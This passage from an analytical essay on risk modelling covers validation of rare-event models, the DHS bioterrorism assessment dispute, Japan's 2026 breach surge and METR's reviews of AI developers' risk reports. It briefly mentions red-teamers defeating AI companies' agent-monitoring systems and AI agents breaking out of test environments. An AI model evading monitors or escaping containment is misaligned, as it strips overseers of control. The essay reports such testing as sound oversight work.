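A grid of such bands is still a risk matrix, though a better one than the colored grid above. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten and each step up on either scale raises the overall rating by one level. An 11 percent chance of losing $1.1 million would then rank one level above a 9 percent chance of losing $9 million, although its expected loss is almost seven times smaller. But a risk on this grid can never outrank one whose expected loss is more than ten times larger, a limit the colored grid lacks.

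Developers often rate the risk of their own systems only in words, which nobody can add up or later show to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 "low", a word as open to interpretation as "meaningful uplift" in a safety framework. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in 1,000 a year, and another one in a million. If 20 such systems are in use and their risks are independent, the first reader should expect about a 2 percent chance each year that at least one causes harm, and the second about a 0.002 percent chance.

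Some frameworks use numerical thresholds. The developer Magic set one at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. An early OpenAI framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure. These thresholds are easier to test than "meaningful uplift", but they measure only how much a model helps attackers, which is one part of the risk.

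A verbal rating may be the most honest answer when the evidence is thin. It would be more useful with a rough range, such as "low, meaning less than one in 10,000 a year". If the developer can't give even a rough range, it should tell readers so.

### How to make a combined estimate more reliable

The simplest improvement is to use fewer parameters. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Splitting a risk into smaller parts can make each one easier to estimate and reveal where a safeguard would help most. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined figure describes none of them. Their rule of thumb is to stop splitting where data exist for the larger step. If records show how often criminals get into company networks,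 there is little point in asking experts to guess the odds for each method of entry.

A detailed model also tends to leave out routes that nobody thought of. Analysts can account for these by adding a leak term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route missing from the model. If two known ways into a network work 20 and 10 percent of the time and are independent, an attacker who tries both has a 28 percent chance of getting in. A leak of 5 percent raises that to about 32 percent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which makes their estimates of success somewhat too low if there are other ways in.

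Where experts can't say how strongly the steps of an attack depend on each other, the assessor can calculate the chance of success if the steps are independent and the highest chance possible under any dependence. The chance of completing every step can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one, so for five steps at 50 percent each, the two figures are 3 percent and 50 percent. If the risk would be acceptable even at 50 percent, the dependence doesn't affect the decision. If it would be acceptable only at 3 percent, the decision relies on the assumption that the steps are independent, and someone needs to justify that assumption.

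Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. The analyst changes one at a time and sees how far the answer moves. For the bus depot, with invented ranges:

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | $2,300 to $23,000 |
| Chance that an intruder gets past the guards | 40% | 30% to 50% | $6,900 to $11,500 |
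| Chance that the sprinklers fail | 25% | 15% to 35% | $6,160 to $12,240 |

The owner would learn more from asking the police about local arson than from testing the sprinklers again. But changing one input at a time can hide how large the expected loss could be. With all three inputs at their worst, it is $38,250, well above any figure in the table. Inputs that share a cause, such as a cut in the owner's security budget, should therefore change together. In the cyberattack study, all four main factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still have left the total uncertain.

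This kind of check is practical only if the model is simple enough. The National Research Council committee found that the bioterrorism assessment was so complex that even sensitivity analysis was difficult, and only the contractor that built the model could run it.

Assessors can also compare several models, as the workshop paper recommends. Weather forecasters average their models as well, giving more weight to those with a better track record. Models of catastrophic AI risk have no track record to weight them by, so an average would mostly reflect which models people chose to build. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they use the same experts and benchmarks. A second model is most informative when it uses different evidence, such as insurers' records of losses instead of experts' estimates of each step.

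## Testing a model of events that have not happened

An assessor who has estimated a risk still has to find out whether the estimate is any good. Engineers divide this work into verification, checking that a model does the calculation its builders intended, and validation, checking its results against what happens in the world.

A spreadsheet for the bus depot passes verification if it correctly calculates $9,200 a year from the owner's inputs. Validating it requires checking whether depots like this one lose that much on average. An insurer with 500 such depots should see about ten attempted arsons a year, of which four start a fire and one starts a fire that the sprinklers fail to put out. A few years of claims would reveal a large error. The owner of a single depot will probably see no fire in 50 years, whether or not the model is right.

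DHS sometimes failed at verification. For example, it admitted a mistake in the BTRA's formula for repeated attacks. A careful reader could find that mistake with algebra, but couldn't use algebra to tell whether the probabilities for terrorists' choices resembled what terrorists would do.

### How modelers test flood and earthquake estimates

The National Research Council committee used natural hazard models as its standard. A flood model is a chain of four estimates that modelers can study separately.

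| Part of the model | What modelers estimate | What could still mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | How often the river carries a given amount of water | Construction upstream and climate change |
| Water level | How high the river stands at that flow | An extreme flood may shift the channel |
| Levee | Whether it holds at that height | Weak soil and poor maintenance in later years |
| Damage | Losses to buildings on the flood plain | Better protection encourages people to build there |

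Records of a river's flow often cover only 50 to 100 years, so estimates of the size of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years are very uncertain if they rely on those records alone. Modelers add records from other rivers in the region and the traces that ancient floods left in the landscape. Even the best flood models cover events that nobody has measured, but they extrapolate from a good deal of evidence.

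A real disaster can test the individual estimates in a risk model as well as its overall result. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, the water in some places rose higher than the levees' designers had planned for and flowed over the top, which was consistent with the engineers' estimate of what the levees could withstand. In other places the estimate was wrong, because the soil under the levees was weaker than expected and they collapsed at water levels they should have survived.

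The standard earthquake model dates from 1968. It divides a region into zones, gives each zone a rate of earthquakes and a spread of sizes, simulates the earthquakes, and calculates how much the shaking weakens before it reaches a site. Each component comes from statistics or physics, so seismologists can test each one without waiting for a disaster.

Some outputs remain hard to check. Only about 20 river floods in the United States since 1900 have killed ten or more people, so there is little evidence for testing a model of flood deaths.

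Even mature models of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. If the factor is ten in each direction and the estimate is one chance in 1,000 a year, the true chance could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The committee did not count this against the models, because modelers could identify and quantify the uncertainty. It also pointed out that the uncertainty exists with or without a risk assessment. An engineer who adds a safety margin to a levee allows for the same uncertainty without stating its size. Nobody should expect a model of AI misuse to be more precise than these mature models.

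### What the department left untested

When committee members asked TRAM's contractors whether anyone had validated the model, the contractors answered that it had undergone "face validation". This meant that either experts had seen no counterintuitive results from the model, or they had seen some and the developers had adjusted it to prevent them.

The committee called this kind of feedback useful but incomplete. It can catch a typing error that ranks a bicycle shed as the most dangerous building in New York. But if developers adjust a model until it agrees with the experts, the experts can't learn from it that they are wrong. The blast simulation DHS ran for the Port Authority was valuable because it predicted more damage than the engineers had expected. If the modelers had treated that surprise as a sign of error, they might have changed the model and lost its most important result.

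Nobody on the committee knew how the BTRA could be validated. Other DHS models were much easier to test. For example, the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center projected the economic damage that Hurricane Ike would do around Houston, but after the storm nobody compared the projection with the actual losses. The modelers explained that Ike had followed a different track from the one they had assumed, so the figures were bound to differ.

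That was a reason to run the model again with the actual track. Running a model on past conditions and comparing its output with what happened is called backtesting. Here it would have separated errors in the weather forecast from errors in the economic model. Of the two, the center was responsible only for the economic model.

The center also modeled an influenza pandemic. For seven scenarios, it estimated how many people would fall ill and die, how many workers would stay home, and how their absence would affect power, water, transport and other services. The analysis included an ordinary flu season for comparison, but nobody checked the model's results against what researchers knew about real flu seasons, which come every year. That check could have shown that the model was a poor guide to a pandemic, though it couldn't have shown that the pandemic estimates were right.

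The rarity of disasters can't excuse these omissions. In both cases the center could have tested part of its model and didn't.

### How far the JASON panel's conclusion reaches

Modelers cannot test a model of nuclear or biological terrorism against past attacks the way they can test a storm model against past storm tracks. *Rare Events* (2009), a study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, examined at the department's request whether anyone could predict such attacks. The panel concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It also called it misguided to argue, as some people had, that the threat was too urgent for the usual scientific tests.

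Simple arithmetic supports the first half of the conclusion. Suppose a model gives a 0.3 percent chance each year of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which is close to the median forecast in several surveys. It would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to reject that estimate as too high at the 5 percent level statisticians often use. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but for the worst attacks that bound is very high. Fifty years without one would rule out only rates above about 6 percent a year, roughly 20 times the forecasters' median.

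But the JASON panel itself described a possible way around the problem. If large events have the same causes as small ones, modelers can test a model on the small events and extrapolate to the large ones. Earthquakes, for example, become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Seismologists can confirm this pattern for small earthquakes and use it to estimate how often very large ones will occur, though they disagree about whether the largest have the same physical causes as small ones.

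The panel tried this on terrorism, using an analysis by Aaron Clauset and colleagues of attacks between 1968 and 2006. The death tolls roughly followed a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. The curve implied that there had been a 23 percent chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, and that there was about a 7 percent chance of another in the next ten years.

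The panel then criticized its own calculation for assuming that the number of attacks per year stays constant and for combining bombs, guns and knives, which have different death tolls. Worst of all, the record can't include types of attack that nobody has yet carried out, such as a nuclear one, so the curve could greatly understate the chance of the deadliest attacks. No attack on the scale of New York's took place in the following ten years, but that fits a forecast of 1 percent or 20 percent about as well as it fits 7 percent.

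Whether a model can be tested therefore depends less on whether the event has happened than on whether something observable shares its causes. A 1,000-year flood has the same causes as smaller floods on the same river, and a theft of 50 million people's data may well be a larger version of a theft of 50,000. An engineered pandemic would spread from person to person, which anthrax sent in a letter does not, so the two have too little in common for one to test a model of the other. For loss of control, the nearest small events are AI agents breaking out of test environments, but it is unclear whether a catastrophe would have the same causes. The panel's conclusion is therefore weakest for ordinary cybercrime and very strong for pandemics and loss of control.

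In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe the same gap in AI risk modeling. The catastrophes have not occurred, and near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. An assessor can't show that an untested model is valid, but the model is meant to help prevent the outcomes that would test it. Their experts considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field and did not agree on what standard of proof would be enough.

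In reply to the second half of the JASON conclusion, Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models are meant to help people make reasonable decisions and don't have to predict the future perfectly. They have a point, because officials have to decide something, and without an untested model they would often rely on a hunch that is also untested. But the same argument could be used to defend any model, including the BTRA. A model deserves more trust than a hunch only if it has passed tests that it could have failed.

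The JASON panel distinguished models that predict from models that give experts insight. It proposed judging an insight model by whether experts other than its developers find it helpful and make better decisions with it. The Port Authority's satisfaction with TRAM is some evidence that it gave insight, but not that its numbers were right.

### Tests that can prove part of a model wrong

The JASON panel advised modelers to work on smaller, testable pieces of the problem. Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend partial validation, in which assessors check one component of a model when they can't check the whole. Their main example is an uplift trial. An assessor can compare the trial's results with the estimate already in the risk model before updating the model.

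The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices refuted the forecast that 27 percent of the people with AI would complete the core tasks. But a risk model might use only the ratio between the two groups' success rates. The forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial would not have refuted a model with that multiplier because it lies within the trial's margin of error.

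Once modelers have used a trial to improve a model, they can't use the same trial to test it. The JASON panel warned that researchers often break this rule without noticing. They test a model on data they had set aside, dislike the result, improve the model and test it again on the same data, which by then have helped to build it.

The cyberattack models could be backtested because they take a benchmark score as an input. An analyst could enter the scores of the AI systems available in 2024 and compare the results with that year's losses. But the experts who supplied the estimates in 2025 already knew roughly what had happened, so the test could provide strong evidence against a model but only weak evidence in its favor.

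A model of a catastrophe usually also implies a rate for its precursors, the less serious events that come before it. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a devastating biological attack at 0.3 percent and the chance that any one attempt succeeds at 1 percent. It then implies 0.3 attempts a year, or three in a decade. If investigators could detect every attempt and found none in ten years, that would count against the model, which implies only a 5 percent chance of that result. Getting equally strong evidence from an absence of successful attacks would take 1,000 years.

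The result would not show which estimate was wrong. Attempts might be rarer than estimated, or they might be both rarer and more likely to succeed, in which case the total risk could still be 0.3 percent. The test also depends on how many attempts investigators detect. If they detect only half, the test takes 20 years.

Anyone who uses precursors as warnings must count false alarms as well as successes. The Chinese government correctly predicted a major earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s, partly from reports of strange animal behavior, but gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake at Tangshan, which killed about a quarter of a million people. The JASON panel reports that China had more than 30 widely publicized warnings in the late 1990s, none accurate. An AI developer that treats every suspicious conversation about microbes as a sign of an attack could likewise cite a real plot it had caught,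 even if it had also raised thousands of false alarms.

Sensitivity analysis tests whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes to the inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the same factors remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. If they don't, the assessor should withdraw any claim to know which factor matters most. Passing this test proves little on its own, because a model that gave the same answer whatever the inputs would also pass.

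Inconsistent estimates can be questioned without data from real attacks. In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues told the language models acting as experts that a hypothetical AI system could do every task up to a certain difficulty. A system that can also do a harder task should help attackers at least as much, yet the language models sometimes estimated that it would help less. One of the human experts, apparently having overlooked the starting value, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

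When two independent models give different figures for the same risk, at least one is wrong. If the figures differ by a factor of ten, at least one is off by a factor of three or more, even if the truth lies between them. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as information about which assumptions matter. Agreement proves less, because both models may have left out the same thing.

An assessor can also test a method on an invented or historical case with a known answer. Brown and Cox did this with plans A and B, and the conventional analysis recommended the worse defense. One such failure refutes the claim that a method works against every attacker.

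A more demanding version would use two teams. One writes a computer simulation of attackers, targets and defenses, and keeps the rules secret. The other estimates the damage using only the kind of evidence a real assessor would have. To test assessments of loss of control, the first team could build an AI system with a hidden fault and see whether the assessors find it. Success would show that the method can work on problems of that kind, though the team that designs the test may overlook the same dangers as the assessors.

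Historical cases are more realistic than invented ones, but everyone knows how they ended. After September 11, many people could point to an earlier prediction of something similar. The JASON panel objected that these claims ignored how many other equally plausible predictions people had made. Historical cases are especially problematic for testing language models, because their training data probably include accounts of any well-known attack. An invented company with invented weaknesses would be a fairer test.

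### Can the autumn of 2026 test the cyberattack models?

Cyberattacks are the best opportunity to test an AI risk model against events, because they happen every day. In their paper on methods, Murray and colleagues list this kind of testing as an advantage of using numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no rise, its builders know they have to review it. In their study of nine types of cyberattack, they are more cautious and tell readers not to treat the results as a forecast of real risk levels. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but events can't test a model until its builders are willing to count a wrong prediction against it.

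The autumn of 2026 looks like a natural test. Companies in Japan must have noticed a change, judging by the numbers they reported to the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the commission's counts of unauthorized access to personal data. The figures for April to August and the daily rates are calculated from those counts.

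| Period | Incidents reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and 15 times the average for the previous fiscal year. The counts leave out banks and telecommunications companies, so the real totals were probably higher.

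The direction of the change fits the models. In one of the nine scenarios, data theft by criminals slightly more capable than amateurs, Murray and colleagues found one of the largest increases in the number of attacks. They also found that the AI of late 2025 did not improve an attack's chance of success. Breaches would rise if there were more attacks with the same success rate, or if better AI also raised the success rate. The Japanese counts don't include failed attacks, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

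The models estimate dollars lost per year to particular kinds of attackers, while the commission counts incidents of every kind in one country. If thieves break into a company that stores data for 50 others, one attack may produce 50 reports. News of a wave of attacks may also lead companies to search their systems and report old breaches. If the share of breaches that companies detect and report doubled, a fivefold rise in reports would mean that the number of breaches had grown only by a factor of 2.5.

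It is also unclear how much of the rise involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, from October 22, reports only a concern about the possible use of Chinese-developed AI. Investigators usually see what an attacker did to the victim's computers, and a program written by an AI system may look just like one written by a person. The best evidence of AI use is on the attacker's computer or in an AI company's records.

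Even a complete record of AI use would not show how many breaches AI had caused. Suppose attackers used AI in 80 of 100 breaches. If 60 of those 80 would have happened anyway, there would have been 80 breaches without AI, so AI raised the number by 25 percent. An analyst who removed every breach that involved AI would be left with 20 and conclude that AI had multiplied breaches by five. The analyst needs to know how many breaches would have happened without AI, a baseline that Jackson and colleagues consider increasingly hard to observe.

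Records of software flaws have similar limits. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

At a steady 1.4 percent, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 instead of fewer than 700. That would be consistent with AI helping attackers. But defenders also use AI to find flaws, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is repaired, so the number of recorded flaws could rise while the risk falls. Attackers have also had less time to exploit the latest flaws, so the final share for 2026 may be higher. Databases of flaws usually don't record whether AI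 played a part, even when other sources confirm it.

The models depend most on data about losses, and those data are the worst. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found a serious lack of data on cyber risk, especially on rare and very costly attacks. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers mostly publicize their successes. Murray and colleagues found that sources gave widely different values for the same quantity. Criminals also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal victims' data and lock them out of their files, but it now increasingly just steals the data. A model of the old method could have become inaccurate within a year of being built.

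Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the cyberattack models and the attacks of autumn 2026. The surge is only weeks old, and an exact comparison may never be possible. But rough data can still settle large disagreements, such as the one between the human experts and the language models about ransomware. If one set of estimates implied a twentyfold increase in losses and the other a twofold increase, insurers' records could rule out the first even if they showed only that AI had multiplied losses by somewhere between 1.5 and six.

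To prepare for such a test, the modelers would have to stop changing the model, enter the benchmark scores of the AI systems that attackers can now get, and convert the result into something that insurers or regulators already count. They would have to announce in advance which result would make them reject the model. Investigators could then look for signs of AI in a random sample of breaches, since the ones that reach the news are unlikely to be typical. A blind test could still use the figures for 2027, but not Japan's October figures, which everyone who might build or adjust a model can already see.

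## Outside review and disclosure

If a model can't be tested against events, other experts have to evaluate it, and they need to see how it works. DHS paid for such a review of its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA). The reviewers and the department disputed basic facts about the model, and an agency that badly needed the results decided not to rely on them.

### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

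In August 2006 a 13-member National Research Council committee met for two days with DHS, its contractor and White House staff. The committee's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) was mild. The committee thought the event-tree method was mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as nuclear safety, and it encouraged DHS to build on it. It asked DHS to state the purpose of the assessment, improve its analysis of intelligent adversaries, and make the results more useful for choosing among remedies. It also warned that its conclusions might change and that it had relied solely on briefings because it had not received the assessment itself in time.

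The same committee's final report, which DHS saw in draft in January 2008, advised against basing any decision on the BTRA until DHS fixed it. According to the National Academies' summary, the committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes that "have corrupted results".

While checking the draft for classified information, DHS staff found what they considered serious inaccuracies and wrote a rebuttal. They first disputed the committee's explanation that it had changed its mind because it received the full assessment only after issuing the interim report. According to DHS, security records showed that copies went to committee chair Gregory Parnell, Gerald Brown and the academies' headquarters on October 16, 2006, at least three months before the interim report came out. DHS conceded that the committee might already have been preparing that report for publication. But the committee had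 known since August that experts supplied fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, so new information can't fully explain why it later treated this as a reason to reject the model.

DHS found only three passages in the draft that alleged specific mathematical errors, and it accepted one of them. The committee believed that where the event tree split into several branches, the computer drew each branch's probability separately, so the probabilities might not add up to 100 percent. DHS replied that it turned each split into a series of two-way choices. With three options, the computer might first draw a 50 percent chance for A, then a 60 percent chance for B if A does not happen. That gives B 30 percent overall and leaves 20 percent for C, so the total is always 100 percent. The committee also questioned the random sampling method, which DHS defended with the same 1987 article the committee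 had cited.

The one real mistake was in the formula for repeated attacks, and it did not change the relative risks. DHS calculated that it would have changed absolute risks by a factor of two, whereas the committee had claimed a factor of ten.

The rebuttal is most convincing on the spread of disease. The committee criticized a model as too complex for the available data, but DHS had presented it as a plan for the 2008 edition. The 2006 edition had used a model of that type for only six of its 28 agents, the contagious ones. DHS also printed passages from the committee's chapter next to nearly identical ones from an email by Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist outside the committee who had spent about an hour on the subject. The academies' peer reviewers were unlikely to catch such problems because they couldn't see the classified assessment.

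DHS had weaker evidence that the BTRA was fit to use. DHS (2008) released a letter about a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for analyzing terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods without giving up probabilities. But the experts did not necessarily know the BTRA, so they could not vouch for it. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who signed the letter with Barry Ezell, directed a research center whose economic models DHS planned to use in the next edition of the BTRA. The committee's chair, Parnell, had an interest too. DHS pointed out that he had spent the previous year presenting the draft's recommended decision model at conferences.

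DHS also stressed that its simpler scoring of the agents had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. If that percentage refers to agents, the two methods disagreed about six or seven of the 28. DHS ran both analyses in the same assessment, so they may also have shared mistaken assumptions. And if simple scoring gives most of the same answers, a 17-stage event tree is harder to justify, which supports the committee's complaint about needless complexity.

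DHS showed that the committee had exaggerated the errors and reviewed one part of the work carelessly, but not that officials could trust the results.

DHS (2008) posted the committee's report, its own rebuttal and 287 pages of supporting material on its website. Readers could see exactly where the two sides disagreed, even without the classified numbers.

In 2010 the National Research Council's second committee found the department's repairs only incremental because the planned changes would do little to simplify the model, would keep the experts' probabilities for terrorists' choices, and would not let officials explore alternatives for themselves. Anthony Cox, who had served on the first committee, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Science panel has “low confidence” in Homeland Security’s risk analyses* (2010) that DHS had built its reporting formats, grant rules and budget decisions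 around threat, vulnerability and consequence, and that staff might find it almost impossible to stop using them. A DHS spokesman replied that the department had addressed many of the issues in the two years since the review began.

### Officials who could not run the model

Only the contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, could run the BTRA. The interim report had noted that an official who wanted to change an assumption had to go through an analyst and wait.

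One of the main customers for the BTRA was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the office in the Department of Health and Human Services that develops and buys vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. BARDA received only a document, without the software or the main input data. This was a serious problem for the office, and it declined to rely on the 2006 or the 2008 edition, on a similar assessment of chemical terrorism, or on the 2008 assessment that combined them.

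BARDA wanted to group all the outcomes in which patients would need help breathing, because the same equipment could prepare hospitals for several agents. Suppose agent X accounts for 30 percent of the total risk and agent Y for 25 percent, but attacks that damage the lungs make up only a third of the risk from X and four fifths of the risk from Y. Breathing equipment would then address 10 percentage points of the total risk from X and 20 from Y. An official who has only the ranking of agents can't calculate this.

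BARDA's staff also complained that the chemical assessment didn't state how much of an agent the attackers released into the air, although doctors can't plan treatment without some idea of the dose. BARDA's experts thought DHS was asking the wrong questions for the next chemical assessment, but DHS wouldn't change them. When BARDA objected that the models were getting more complicated, it learned that DHS had scheduled simplifications for several years later. One staff member told the committee that the office could make "much better decisions" if it had the database and intermediate results.

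Steven Bennett, who had managed the BTRA for DHS, told the committee that other customers were satisfied, naming the White House Homeland Security Council, the Pentagon and the Food and Drug Administration. His account was not independent, but James Petro, a White House official, had also told the first committee in person that the relative rankings were useful.

These reactions are compatible because Petro's staff wanted to know which agents to worry about most, while BARDA had to decide what to buy. The committee didn't think other customers' satisfaction was a reason to disregard the health department's concerns. BARDA's refusal is the more informative reaction, because its staff had tried to use the results to make a purchasing decision and could name what was missing.

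The dependence on contractors affected DHS too. The National Research Council committee found that contractors, universities and government laboratories developed, tested and ran many of the department's models and interpreted the results. Some of the models were proprietary. The committee was not always sure that DHS leaders understood the assumptions behind the BTRA and TRAM. An agency whose leaders don't understand a model's assumptions can't easily tell whether an outside critic of the model is right.

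### When the assessor sells the product

An AI developer that assesses its own model gains from a low risk estimate, because it makes money once customers can use the model. DHS earned nothing by finding that the risk of bioterrorism was low. The developer's risk report may still be right, but this incentive gives readers a reason to want someone else to check it.

The most thorough published check so far examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI greatly accelerates the development of more capable AI, developers and governments will have less time to notice dangers and respond. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark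 scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

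METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact any nonpublic information, but METR had the right to reveal that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

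Readers can therefore see the estimate but only part of the evidence for it. An analysis that gives 1.1 implies almost no acceleration, so METR's judgment that the true figure is near two must rest partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's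 leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate. But the data were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the sentence left out the real possibility that the company had passed the mark. Readers without the private version could not have noticed the omission.

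METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used a model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The company's argument also did not account for the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially at an earlier stage. These criticisms are some evidence that METR's reviews are independent, even though METR needs Anthropic's permission to conduct them.

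METR has had less access in some reviews than it had in the autumn. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary. A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models would not pursue harmful aims of their own. The reviewers used only the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

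| METR review, 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October, misalignment | The company's internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| November, research acceleration | Eleven weeks of work at the company, with interviews and internal data | Could redact nonpublic information, but METR could say so |

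The veto is a problem even though Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Suppose reviewers examine ten risk reports and find serious faults in three, and developers veto those three reviews. The public then sees seven reviews, all favorable. If reviewers may at least announce that a developer blocked their work, the public also sees three warnings. METR's terms in November were better in this respect, although Anthropic redacted far more.

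### Reviews of other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that it did not have to leave out any information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A review of several companies can therefore be fairly open, at least when it doesn't touch on the research methods that give one company an advantage over another.

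OpenAI has also let outsiders test particular systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier that year, also successfully. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, and in 2025 it reviewed the methods behind OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss. METR also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

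These reviews look for specific faults, which is often more useful than another opinion about overall risk. If a reviewer gets past a monitoring system, the developer can't explain that away. But METR's list up to early November 2026 includes no review of another developer's risk report comparable to its reviews of Anthropic's. As a result, the public knows most about the faults in the reports of Anthropic, the company that has let reviewers in most often. Unless every developer has to accept review, a company can avoid this kind of criticism by keeping reviewers out.

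METR is funded by donations, and companies give it access and free use of their models. Its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove. This arrangement is better than taking fees from the companies it reviews, but a reviewer that needs a company's permission to return still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### What developers have to disclose

The rules in Europe, California and New York divide information between governments and the public in different ways.

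| Rules | What the government gets | What the public gets | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The full safety framework and a risk report on each covered model | Summaries, if the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk | Expected, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from models in internal use | The framework, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
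| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The framework | Optional |

Developers who sign the EU Code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception may matter a good deal because few organizations have METR's experience.

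The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But no independent reader routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. If Anthropic had published only the public version of its August report, a reader in California could have learned that something was missing, but not that the company thought it might have passed a factor of two.

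The US government has its own testing arrangements, but little is known about them. A presidential order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the government's tests are better than the developers' own.

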